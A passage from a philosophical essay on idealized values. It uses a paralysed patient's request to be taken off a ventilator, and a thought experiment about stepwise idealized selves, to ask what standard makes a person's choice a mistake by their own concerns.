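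His main example is Mr. R., a father of three whom a riding accident has left paralysed and dependent on a ventilator. A few days later, he asks the doctors to disconnect it. Two years earlier, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. He might also say now that he most values seeing his son get married next year. He could then see, by thinking about his own concerns, that his request conflicts with them. Whether or not he does, his request could be a mistake by the standard of those concerns, rather than by a stranger's values or a standard that depends on whom he happens to trust that week.

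This standard is firmer than Carlsmith's and much less demanding than full information. It also fits the suggestion in his 2026 essay that one way of extending our values to new cases may be ours even if no way is objectively correct. But it depends on the difference between deliberation and nonrational conversion, and Oskar's novel seems to fall between the two. It could also miss some of what is good for people, since Hawkins may be right that the best choice is sometimes one a person can't yet recognize as good.

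The standard must also specify whose recognition counts. One reader of Carlsmith's essay proposed idealizing in small steps, with the self at each step approving the next. Joe might come to trust a slightly better informed Joe, who trusts a slightly better informed one, and so on for a million steps until the last of them trusts Galaxy Joe. If each self's trust is enough to pass authority to the next, choosing the puppies is a mistake after all. But if the original Joe has to recognize each later self by his own deliberation, their authority extends only as far as he can follow the reasons, and he may choose the puppies.
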